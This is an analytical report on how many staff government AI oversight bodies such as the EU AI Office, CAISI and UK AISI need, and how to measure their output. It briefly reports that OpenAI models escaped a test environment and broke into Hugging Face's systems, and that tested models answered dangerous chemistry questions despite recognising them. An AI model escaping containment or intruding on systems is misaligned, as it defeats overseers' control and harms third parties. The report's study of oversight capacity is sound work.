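### Applying the formula to CAISSI and the EU AI Office

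The American centre, CAISSI, received seventeen "taskings" under the president's AI Action Plan, but there are no published figures for the hours they take. They cover measurement science, voluntary standards, security research, national security evaluations, coordination between agencies and analysis of global competition. CAISSI would need 17 people for this work if each tasking occupied one person on average, and 85 if each occupied five. The analysis of global competition is open-ended, and the number of evaluations depends partly on the developers, who take part voluntarily.

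The EU AI Office has "well over 100 responsibilities", according to Transformer. Covering 100 responsibilities would take 50 people if each needed half a person's time, and 200 if each needed two people. The two units closest to enforcement have 71 people, which is within that range, so the number of responsibilities doesn't show whether the office is understaffed.

Better estimates are possible for some tasks because EU rules generate a fairly predictable flow of documents. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), developers of the most advanced models must notify the office when they expect a model in training to cross the threshold for systemic risk. Those that have signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, also submit a safety framework and a report on each such model by the time it goes on the market. Gardhouse and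 colleagues count 24 signatories. The office could forecast the number of reports next year from last year's releases, but the staff time needed would still depend on whether it chose a ten-hour check that nothing is missing or a 120-hour examination of the evidence.

Other frequencies depend on how the office decides to enforce the Act. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the office could routinely send information requests to every signatory or wait until something goes wrong. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can negotiate binding commitments with a developer instead of pursuing a fine. Developers that haven't signed the code can expect more requests, so a company's decision to sign also affects the workload.

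AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), an article on a Czech technology site, similarly predicts that the safety unit, with a team of 36, will mostly react to complaints, and that systematic enforcement will become possible at about 80 staff. The article gives no calculation for the figure of 80, but it is right that the number of staff needed depends on the style of enforcement.

Incidents are the hardest to forecast. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The July case was also legally awkward because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to a New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk,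 2026). Lawyers may therefore spend many hours deciding whether the office has a case.

A realistic workload estimate would include time for coordinating with other regulators, which is easy to leave out because it isn't anyone's main task. *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) counts 171 EU digital laws and 315 bodies that enforce them. TikTok's recommendation system alone falls under four laws, including the AI Act.

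The Commission has made at least one estimate tied to particular duties. In November 2025 the AI Office planned to hire 53 more people to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*). The Council of the EU gave final approval to the reform in June 2026. Because the figure matches extra people to extra work, it comes closer to measuring need than most proposals. To check it, an outsider would need to know how many cases the Commission expected and how long it thought each would take.

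### Comparing with other supervisors

Regulators of older industries have had decades to develop staffing rules. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, has long stationed at least two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. Two people for each of the 24 signatories would make 48, but the workload per AI developer varies much more than the workload per nuclear plant, since one company might release six frontier models in a year while another releases none.

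The workload method is hard to apply, even for an established aviation regulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration introduced a staffing model for its safety inspectors in 2009. Four years later, the transport department's inspector general found that the agency still did not fully rely on the results, and criticised the model's data as incomplete, inaccurate and outdated. The agency had thousands of inspectors and a long history of inspections to learn from, whereas the EU AI Office has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026.

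A simpler approach is to compare the number of supervisors with the size of the industry. In its review of the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, the Federal Reserve found that American banking assets grew by 37 percent between 2016 and 2022 while its own supervisory staff shrank by 3 percent. These figures suggest a shortage, but more supervisors might not have saved the bank, because the review also found that supervisors had identified some of its weaknesses and failed to make it fix them quickly enough.

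Copying another agency's size also assumes that the agency has the right number of staff. Zenner and Koomen report that Germany's data protection authorities issued 416 fines in 2024, Spain's issued 281 and Italy's 140, while a dozen EU countries issued fewer than ten each. Fines are a rough measure of performance, and the countries differ greatly in size, but anyone using a data protection authority as a model would still first have to decide which one was doing its job properly.

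The closest precedent is probably the Commission's team for the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Like the AI Office, it supervises a small number of very large companies and can prepare fines without going through national regulators. Within months of the main duties taking effect in August 2023, the Commission opened proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. However, Christoph notes that the team was larger than the AI Office's and had years of experience enforcing competition law. It also didn't have to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

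Gardhouse and colleagues compare the AI Office with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR employs 30 people and concentrates almost entirely on the risks of AI agents, which Gardhouse and colleagues take as a sign that the office is too small to cover every risk. Multiplying METR's 30 staff by the four systemic risks, to get 120, would not give a reliable estimate of the staff needed, because METR also develops new test methods, which a regulator could borrow, and its size reflects its funding as well as the amount of work.

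A German draft law would give the country's national AI authority 100 full-time equivalent staff. The authority would also run a sandbox and a help desk for companies, so that total is a poor guide to how many people an AI testing unit needs.

### Proposals for the EU AI Office

Several people and organisations have proposed staff numbers for the AI Office. The proposals cover different groups of staff, so the one with the highest number isn't necessarily the most ambitious.

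| Proposed by | Number | Staff covered | Deadline | Reported basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Voss, member of the European Parliament | Over 200 | Regulation and safety units | End of 2025 | Comparison with the Digital Services Act team and the UK institute |
| Experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice | 100 FTE | Safety unit | None reported | Insufficient resources for enforcement |
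| The same experts | 200 FTE | Everyone implementing the AI Act | None reported | Insufficient resources for enforcement |
| Pour Demain, a think tank | At least 160 | Supervision of general-purpose models | 2030 | Planned staff and budget inadequate for expected enforcement |

Voss (2024), in *Getting serious about AI rules*, argued mainly by comparison. He wanted "the same ambition" for AI as for the Digital Services Act, for which the European Commission had promised 200 people by the end of 2025. He also wrote that the UK had five times the EU's capacity for AI oversight, with over 150 staff compared with about 30.

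Those two figures are not quite comparable. The 150 included the British institute's policy and operations staff, while the 30 were only the people implementing the Act, out of about 85 in the AI Office. Voss himself pointed out that the UK had no equivalent law to enforce. The size of its institute shows how many people a well-funded government could recruit, but not how many a regulator needs.

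His stronger argument was about delays. A template for reporting training data was months late, and the Commission had opened a consultation on prohibited uses of AI only three months before the rules took effect. Missed deadlines are evidence of a shortage, but we can't tell from them whether 20 or 170 more staff are needed. They can also have other causes, such as slow approval by senior officials.

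The experts who led the drafting of the code also put the number of staff needed at 200. They knew in detail what the code would require, so their judgement deserves some weight. But Gardhouse and colleagues report no workload calculation behind their numbers, and the figure may match Voss's only because 200 was already circulating in Brussels.

Pour Demain's estimate of 160 staff is the most widely repeated. Christoph reports Pour Demain's conclusion that the office's projected staffing and budget appear inadequate, but not how it arrived at 160. According to AI Founders, eight think tanks and dozens of experts then signed an open letter asking for 160 people by 2030. This may be the July 2026 letter that The Next Web describes, in which think tanks, members of the European Parliament and AI experts urged the office to use its powers as soon as concerns arise. The signatures show that many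 informed people think the office is too small, but they don't provide a second estimate of how many staff it needs.

Running the formula backwards is one way to test the figure of 160 staff. At 1,400 productive hours each, 160 people can do 224,000 hours of work a year, or 6.4 times the total in the illustrative example. With the same mix of tasks, they could read 192 safety reports, evaluate 64 models and investigate 77 incidents. If the office expects far fewer of each by 2030, supporters of the figure would have to show that the work takes longer than the example assumes. It may well take longer, since an evaluation that covers all four risks could easily take several times 1,500 hours.

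Some critics have avoided giving a number. In May 2026, Voss and four other members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission that the office's resources did "not appear aligned with the scale and complexity" of its tasks. This criticism is easier to defend than a precise target, but the Commission cannot use it to work out how many staff to budget for.

### The US bill of June 2026

Congress has faced the same problem with money. On 25 June 2026, the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the American centre in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal year 2027 to 2032, twice what Congress provided for 2026. Authorisation alone doesn't provide the money, so Congress would still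 have to appropriate it each year.

The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the $20 million "insufficient" for the centre's responsibilities. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. He told the committee it was "not possible right now to know exactly" how much money the centre needed. He also proposed removing a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, but withdrew that too, acknowledging that the right number was not yet clear. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher budget and promised to work on the amount later.

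If the centre spent as much per employee as UK AISI, about $440,000 including computing and other costs, the $20 million budget would support about 45 people and the $100 million budget about 230. If all the money went on staff at $200,000 each, the budgets would support 100 and 500 people. Whether the cap matters depends on which budget Congress chooses. A cap of 100 experts, for example, would make no difference to a centre that could afford only 45 people.

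The committee could have responded to Obernolte's admission by requiring the centre to report how many evaluations it completed, how many hours each one took, and how many it turned down for lack of staff. A year of these records would be a better basis than another hearing for choosing between $20 million and $100 million.

The full House does not appear to have voted on the bill by early December 2026. Obernolte has meanwhile introduced another bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from a broader draft called the Great American AI Act. Its requirements for developers include independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). If the act became law, government staff would have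 to read what developers submitted, so an estimate based on CAISI's present voluntary work would be too low.

### Asking staff and agencies

People who do the work notice shortages that a formula might miss. For the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's report *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), a White House group surveyed federal employees about gaps in AI capacity and received 161 responses from 36 agencies. Over half of respondents believed their organisations lacked the right positions to build, manage or procure AI.

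An average of between four and five responses per agency is far too few to show which agencies had a problem. Even a random sample of 161 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and the task force does not describe its sample as random. The result is also about AI for the government's own use rather than oversight of developers, and "over half" cannot be converted into a number of jobs.

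Other answers in the survey suggest that hiring alone would not have solved the problem. About half of the respondents had no access to the data, software or computing power needed to build, test or audit AI, and the same proportion reported no clear process for requesting them. Without computing power, an evaluator can't repeat the tests in a developer's report. The EU AI Office could face similar limits. Gardhouse and colleagues find its plans for obtaining computing power unclear, and The Next Web reports that it has struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

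The task force also collected figures from agencies. Those outside the Defense Department planned to hire over 500 people for AI and related jobs by September 2025, and reported that they required over 350 more to meet current needs. These figures provide a numerical estimate and separate what agencies required from what they expected to get. But the jobs included lawyers, program managers and recruiters, and agencies that hope for a bigger budget have a reason to report high figures. The Defense Department planned to hire over 9,000 people by fiscal year 2025, about 18 times as many as all the other agencies combined, which suggests that it may have counted a much wider range of jobs.

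### NSF's projections of hiring

NSF's 2024 report also contains numbers that look like estimates of need. It projects that federal agencies will have to hire between 730 and 1,100 AI workers in 2028 in a "moderate" scenario, and between 2,300 and 3,400 in an "accelerated" one. In the moderate scenario, the federal AI workforce grows by 17.6 percent in five years, or about 3.3 percent a year. In the accelerated scenario, it doubles over the same period, growing about 15 percent a year.

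NSF calls these scenarios hypothetical, and they start from the number of AI workers the government already has. If it had 10,000, the moderate scenario would bring the total to 11,760, whether the government needed 30,000 or only 8,000. Universities can use the projections to see how many graduates the government would recruit if its AI workforce grew at a certain rate, but the projections don't show whether that rate is too fast or too slow.

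NSF also found that demand for people with master's degrees and doctorates will be well above the number likely to enter federal service, but the size of that gap depends on the assumed growth. The assumptions are already out of date, since the 22 large agencies that GAO studied lost 11 percent of their staff in 2025.

The report lists areas where the government probably needs more people, including "expert practitioners of AI oversight and safety", but it gives no separate projection for this group. Applying the general growth rates to such a small group would make little sense, because one new law could double the work of overseeing AI without changing the demand for data scientists.

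### AI tools and faster releases

Even a good estimate of how many staff are needed could go out of date quickly, because AI is changing both the amount of oversight work and the time it takes. CAISSI already uses automated red-teaming and automated evaluations of cyber capabilities, and is building systems to run large-scale tests quickly. It does not say how many hours these save.

How many staff AI tools could save depends on how much of each evaluation they can do. In the illustrative example, each evaluation takes 1,500 hours. Suppose evaluators spend 900 of those hours writing test code, running it and sorting the results, and AI tools eventually do all of this. Evaluators would still spend the other 600 hours deciding what to test, judging whether a result is real and discussing it with the developer. Ten evaluations would then take 6,000 staff hours instead of 15,000, and the number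 of evaluators would fall from about 11 to just over four. The whole unit would shrink much less, from 25 people to about 19, because its investigators and lawyers would have as much work as before.

More frequent releases push the other way. If r is the number of evaluations as a multiple of today's, and s is the share of hours that tools save on each, then:

new hours / old hours = r × (1 − s)

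If the tools save 60 percent of staff time per model, the unit will again need its original 15,000 hours once it has to evaluate 25 models a year instead of ten. If they save only 30 percent, because staff have to check the tools' output, 14 or 15 models a year are enough to cancel the gain.

Evaluations may also get longer. Gardhouse and colleagues cite UK AISI research which found that models succeed more often at cybersecurity tasks when testers give them a larger computing budget. A short test with a small computing budget can therefore underestimate how dangerous a model is. Much of the extra cost of longer tests is for computing, but they also produce more material for someone to interpret.

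AI agents could add monitoring work. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that regulators need continuing information about how agents behave in use, because the risks change as people give them new tools and permissions. If the illustrative unit spent 100 hours a month monitoring each of ten models, it would need 12,000 hours a year, or the work of nearly nine people. This is more than the 9,000 hours the tools saved on evaluations.

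None of these percentages comes from a real institute, and neither CAISSI nor the EU AI Office appears to publish how many hours its staff spend on an evaluation. Either could log those hours by task, note which tools the staff used, and recalculate its staffing needs every few months. That would be safer than fixing a target for 2030 now.

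## Judging capacity by work done and by country rankings

A government can hire every evaluator its workload calls for and still oversee very little, because the evaluators may have no models to test or no permission to report what they find. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, draw a distinction that helps here, although they are writing about the oversight of research inside AI companies. They define oversight as understanding a process and exercising informed control over it. Oversight capacity is the ability to do this, which depends on expertise, labour and monitoring tools. An organisation can leave its capacity unused to save money or through negligence, so they treat the oversight it achieves as a separate quantity. What matters most to them is the gap:

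oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Suppose 15 new models a year warrant a government test. An institute has enough staff to test ten, but developers give it access to only four, which leaves a gap of 11 untested models. Hiring enough evaluators to test all 15 would leave the gap at 11, while getting access to six more models would reduce it to five with the current staff.

Staff numbers measure one part of capacity. To judge what a body achieves, an outsider has to look at its output, such as the models it has tested or the demands it has made of developers.

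### What the three bodies have produced

The American centre, CAISI, has the clearest count of tests. Its parent agency, NIST, announced in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. This running total isn't broken down by year or by whether the model had been released.

A total of 40 evaluations also gives little idea of how many people did the work. At 1,500 hours each, the figure in the earlier workload example, they would take 60,000 hours, or about 43 years of one person's productive time. At 100 hours each, they would take less than three years. Over a two-year period, the same total could therefore come from about 20 people or from only one or two.

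In June the administration told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Hsiao (2026) in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and by November the centre was still not publishing its research, ABC News reported.

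Scale AI has since published some of its joint work with the centre. In October, it released DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either harmless or dangerous purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first benchmark from a partnership announced 20 months earlier, in February 2025. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which typically got about half the questions right. Models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous usually answered it anyway. The result is useful, but an outsider can't tell how much of the work government staff did.

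The EU AI Office sent its first formal information requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, 22 days after its enforcement powers began. That is quick for a public body, though the office had known for two years when its powers would start and could have drafted the questions in advance. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents providers, so he is well placed to know what the requests contained, but he doesn't say how many the office sent. The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models.

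UK AISI does not appear to publish a yearly total of its tests, but NIST reports that OpenAI and Anthropic made security improvements after research and evaluations by the American centre and UK AISI. A fix is better evidence of oversight than a completed test, because someone had to find a real problem and persuade the company to act on it. However, NIST is describing its own centre's success, and it does not say how many of the problems testers found the companies did not fix.

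### Whether output follows staff numbers

The three bodies are too few, and their jobs too different, for a statistical comparison. Information requests and model evaluations can't sensibly be added together, and dividing the number of either by headcount doesn't measure productivity. Changes within each body are more informative, and the two clearest changes had little to do with staffing.

The EU AI Office already had more than 100 staff in 2025 but sent no formal requests of this kind until August 2026, when the law first allowed it to. The American centre stopped publishing reports in June, apparently on instruction. ABC News mentions departures from the centre, but even a complete turnover of staff wouldn't explain a ban on publication. An analyst who measured capacity by public reports would conclude that the centre lost all its capacity that month.

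Output can therefore be compared fairly only between bodies with similar legal powers. UK AISI and CAISI can't compel a developer to answer questions, so both would score zero on a count of formal requests. A count of model tests would understate the work of the EU AI Office, which also has to write guidance and prepare cases.

The American institute has unusually good access to models for a body that relies on voluntary cooperation. After agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, every major American developer was taking part in testing before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models from five major labs* adds that developers supply versions with reduced safeguards. Evaluators can measure what these versions can do without first getting around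 refusals, so they learn more from the same hours of work. Developers may also be more willing to share such versions with an institute whose researchers they respect. Institutes with more skilled staff would then tend to have better access too, and a comparison of institutes could credit the staff with results that the access made possible.

Computing budgets cause a similar problem, since tests with more computing power tend to reveal more capabilities. UK AISI has a much larger budget than CAISI, so a difference in their findings might be due more to computing power than to the number or quality of their staff.

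Secrecy limits what outsiders can count. In September, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies for details of how the government tests frontier models. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the White House's cyber office later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. There are good reasons to keep some results private, since a detailed report on how a model helps with chemical weapons could help someone make them. But those reasons don't apply to the number of models tested, the dates of the tests, or the number of problems that developers fixed.

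A better measure would be the share of new frontier models that a body tests before release. If developers released 20 such models in a year and an institute tested 12 of them in time, its coverage would be 60 percent. The institute could also publish the median number of days it had for each test, so that a two-day check didn't count the same as a two-month study. Coverage also reflects some of the demand for oversight. If releases rose from 20 to 40 a year and the institute still tested 12, its coverage would fall to 30 percent.

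Chan and colleagues also suggest that companies review how effective their oversight has been, though they rate this the most laborious of their oversight measures. Governments could do the same after serious incidents. After OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026, for instance, a reviewer could have asked whether any government had tested those models and looked for that behaviour, and whether anyone had acted on the findings. The answers would help distinguish a shortage of evaluators from a lack of access or a warning that officials ignored.

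### How country assessments score expertise

Assessments of whole countries could make comparison easier, but they mostly score laws and institutions. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, covers 24 countries. Its researchers used public information to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, then used the answers to place it in one of five tiers, from S (highest) to D, on each of 22 indicators. They say the results are not a ranking, and they don't calculate an overall score.

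None of the 130 questions covers the number of staff. The closest indicator covers resources and the capacity to implement policy. To reach tier A, a country needs a permanent body or a dedicated position for AI governance, mandatory rules for the government's own use of AI, and one further item, such as an AI training program for civil servants. A country could meet these requirements with one official, a policy on office chatbots and a training course. Even so, only seven of the 24 countries reached tier A or S.

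A public budget for AI governance also counts as a yes, whatever its size, so the budgets of CAISSI and UK AISI would both count as a yes.

A country's rating on the indicator for red-teaming and safety evaluation can reflect skills outside its government. A country reaches tier A if "domestic institutions" have published red-team results for specific models and evaluations of whole systems or agents, and the sources include companies' own documentation. A country with a strong AI company and no government evaluators could apparently qualify. The World Internet Conference set out to assess the preparedness of whole countries, so this is reasonable, but it would mislead anyone who read the tier as a measure of state capacity.

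The assessment sometimes requires evidence of action as well as written commitments. For the top two tiers on incident reporting, a country must have an official channel, a legal duty to report, and a public record of authorities handling a case since 2024. Only six countries met this standard. The highest tiers for deployment controls require evidence that an authority has suspended, withdrawn or restricted a system, and five countries met them. But the number of cases doesn't affect the tier, so a regulator that acted once in two and a half years can score as well as one that acts every month.

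The assessment would also have been slow to reflect the halt to American publications. It accepts records of action from January 2024 to the end of August 2026, so the centre's earlier reports would still have counted two months after it was told to stop. Conversely, countries that publish little can lose marks, because "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched.

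In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) propose a way to score a country's official documents. They state that the scores do not estimate whether enforcement succeeds. They designed the framework around seven countries and the EU but leave the full scoring to later work. Evaluators would give each sub-criterion a mark from 1 (absent) to 5 (comprehensive) and cite the provision that justifies it. If the available sources don't settle whether a provision exists, evaluators would mark the item "not scorable" instead of giving it a 1, so that missing information isn't treated as a missing policy.

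Two sub-criteria deal most directly with staff. One covers an oversight body's resources and expertise. For a 5, the documents must guarantee substantial long-term funding, require specific expertise, and include plans to recruit, retain and train staff. The other covers whether a policy accounts for the staff needed to carry it out, and a "realistic assessment" earns a 4. A government could score high on both before hiring anyone. Article 70 of the EU's AI Act would probably score fairly well because it lists required expertise.

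Staffing also has very little effect on the total. Each of the five categories is worth 20 percent, divided equally among its criteria and then among their sub-criteria. The relevant category has six criteria. The sub-criterion on resources and expertise is one of four under its criterion, and the one on human resources is one of three. Their combined weight is:

0.20 × 1/6 × (1/4 + 1/3) = 0.019

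That is slightly under 2 percent. Going from 1 to 5 on both would raise a country's overall score by less than 0.08 on a five-point scale, so two countries with nearly identical overall scores could have made very different plans for staffing. Prabhakar and colleagues advise readers to start with the detailed scores, and allow evaluators to use other weights if they declare them in advance.

They also acknowledge that their method can underrate an institution that works well without detailed published rules. UK AISI, which began without statutory powers, could be an example. The method is as likely to overrate an institution. It would use an oversight body's founding documents to score its independence, and those documents wouldn't mention an informal instruction to report to the White House.

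Either assessment could fairly easily also ask how many full-time equivalent staff the government employs to test frontier models, and how many models those staff tested last year. Many governments would be unable or unwilling to answer, but recording "unknown" would still be more useful than giving a high mark for planning to recruit.

### E-government scores and recorded incidents

Some researchers use existing statistics as a proxy for administrative capacity so they can look for a relationship between capacity and outcomes. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) compared ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. Niu's theory is that officials or AI systems that filter information can take real power from the leaders they serve, as chancellors sometimes did in imperial China. Niu expected that a highly digitised administration might deal with AI failures internally, so fewer would become public.

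Niu measured digitisation with the UN's Online Service Index, which scores how extensive and sophisticated a government's online services are. It is one of three parts of the UN's E-Government Development Index, along with measures of education and telecommunications. The outcome variable was whether the AI Incident Database, which draws on news stories and other public reports, listed any incident for a country in a given year.

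Niu compared each country with itself over time, allowed for a general trend across the years, and used the previous year's digitisation score. The main results were:

| Outcome | Estimated effect of online services | Standard error | Country-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any recorded incident (linear model) | −1.004 | 0.498 | 80 |
| Any recorded incident (logit model) | −6.337 | 3.190 | 48 |
| Rate of incidents per million people | −0.018 | 0.124 | 80 |

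The UN index runs from 0 to 1. In the linear estimate, a rise of 0.1 was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance of any recorded incident. With only ten countries, this estimate is very uncertain, and a 95 percent interval runs from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of about one. The logit estimate is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, but it uses only the six countries that had incidents in some years and none in others.

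The UN publishes its index every two years, so many of the yearly values must be repeated or filled in, and the 80 observations contain less information than 80 independent ones would. The regression behind the third result uses all 80 country-years, including those with no incidents, so it can't isolate the rate of incidents once one has become visible, which is how Niu describes the result.

Niu does not claim that digital governments are safer or less safe. Fewer recorded incidents could mean that officials prevent failures or that they keep them quiet, and the data can't distinguish between the two. Niu leans towards the second, more worrying explanation, citing Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In both cases, a highly digitised government harmed people for a long time before the scale of the problem became widely known. These cases show that harm can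 stay hidden, but not how often it does, since Niu could only choose cases that eventually came out.

The difficulty is that recorded incidents depend on two things:

recorded incidents = actual incidents × share recorded

Suppose a country has 100 AI failures a year and the public learns of 5 percent of them, so an incident database records five. The government then hires investigators and requires companies to report failures. The new staff prevent 40 failures a year and record 30 percent of the remaining 60. The database now shows 18 incidents a year instead of five, although the country has become safer. A researcher who treated the database as a measure of harm would wrongly conclude that hiring investigators had increased harm.

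Finding failures is part of oversight staff's job, so new staff should increase the number of recorded failures at first, even if they later reduce the number that occur. This bias would be strongest in comparisons between countries, since most of the 24 countries in the World Internet Conference's assessment lacked well-established arrangements for reporting incidents.

Online services are also a poor proxy for the ability to oversee frontier AI. A government can have an excellent tax website and nobody who could test a model for dangerous capabilities. Its builders might be good engineers, but the UN score wouldn't change if they all moved to an AI safety institute, as long as the website kept working.

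To find out whether oversight staff reduce harm, researchers would need to estimate the share of failures that gets recorded. They could examine a random sample of AI systems each year and check how many of the failures they found were already on the public record. If only five of 50 were, the recorded share would be about 10 percent. Comparing this share before and after a regulator expanded would show whether a rise in recorded incidents came from more failures or from better detection.
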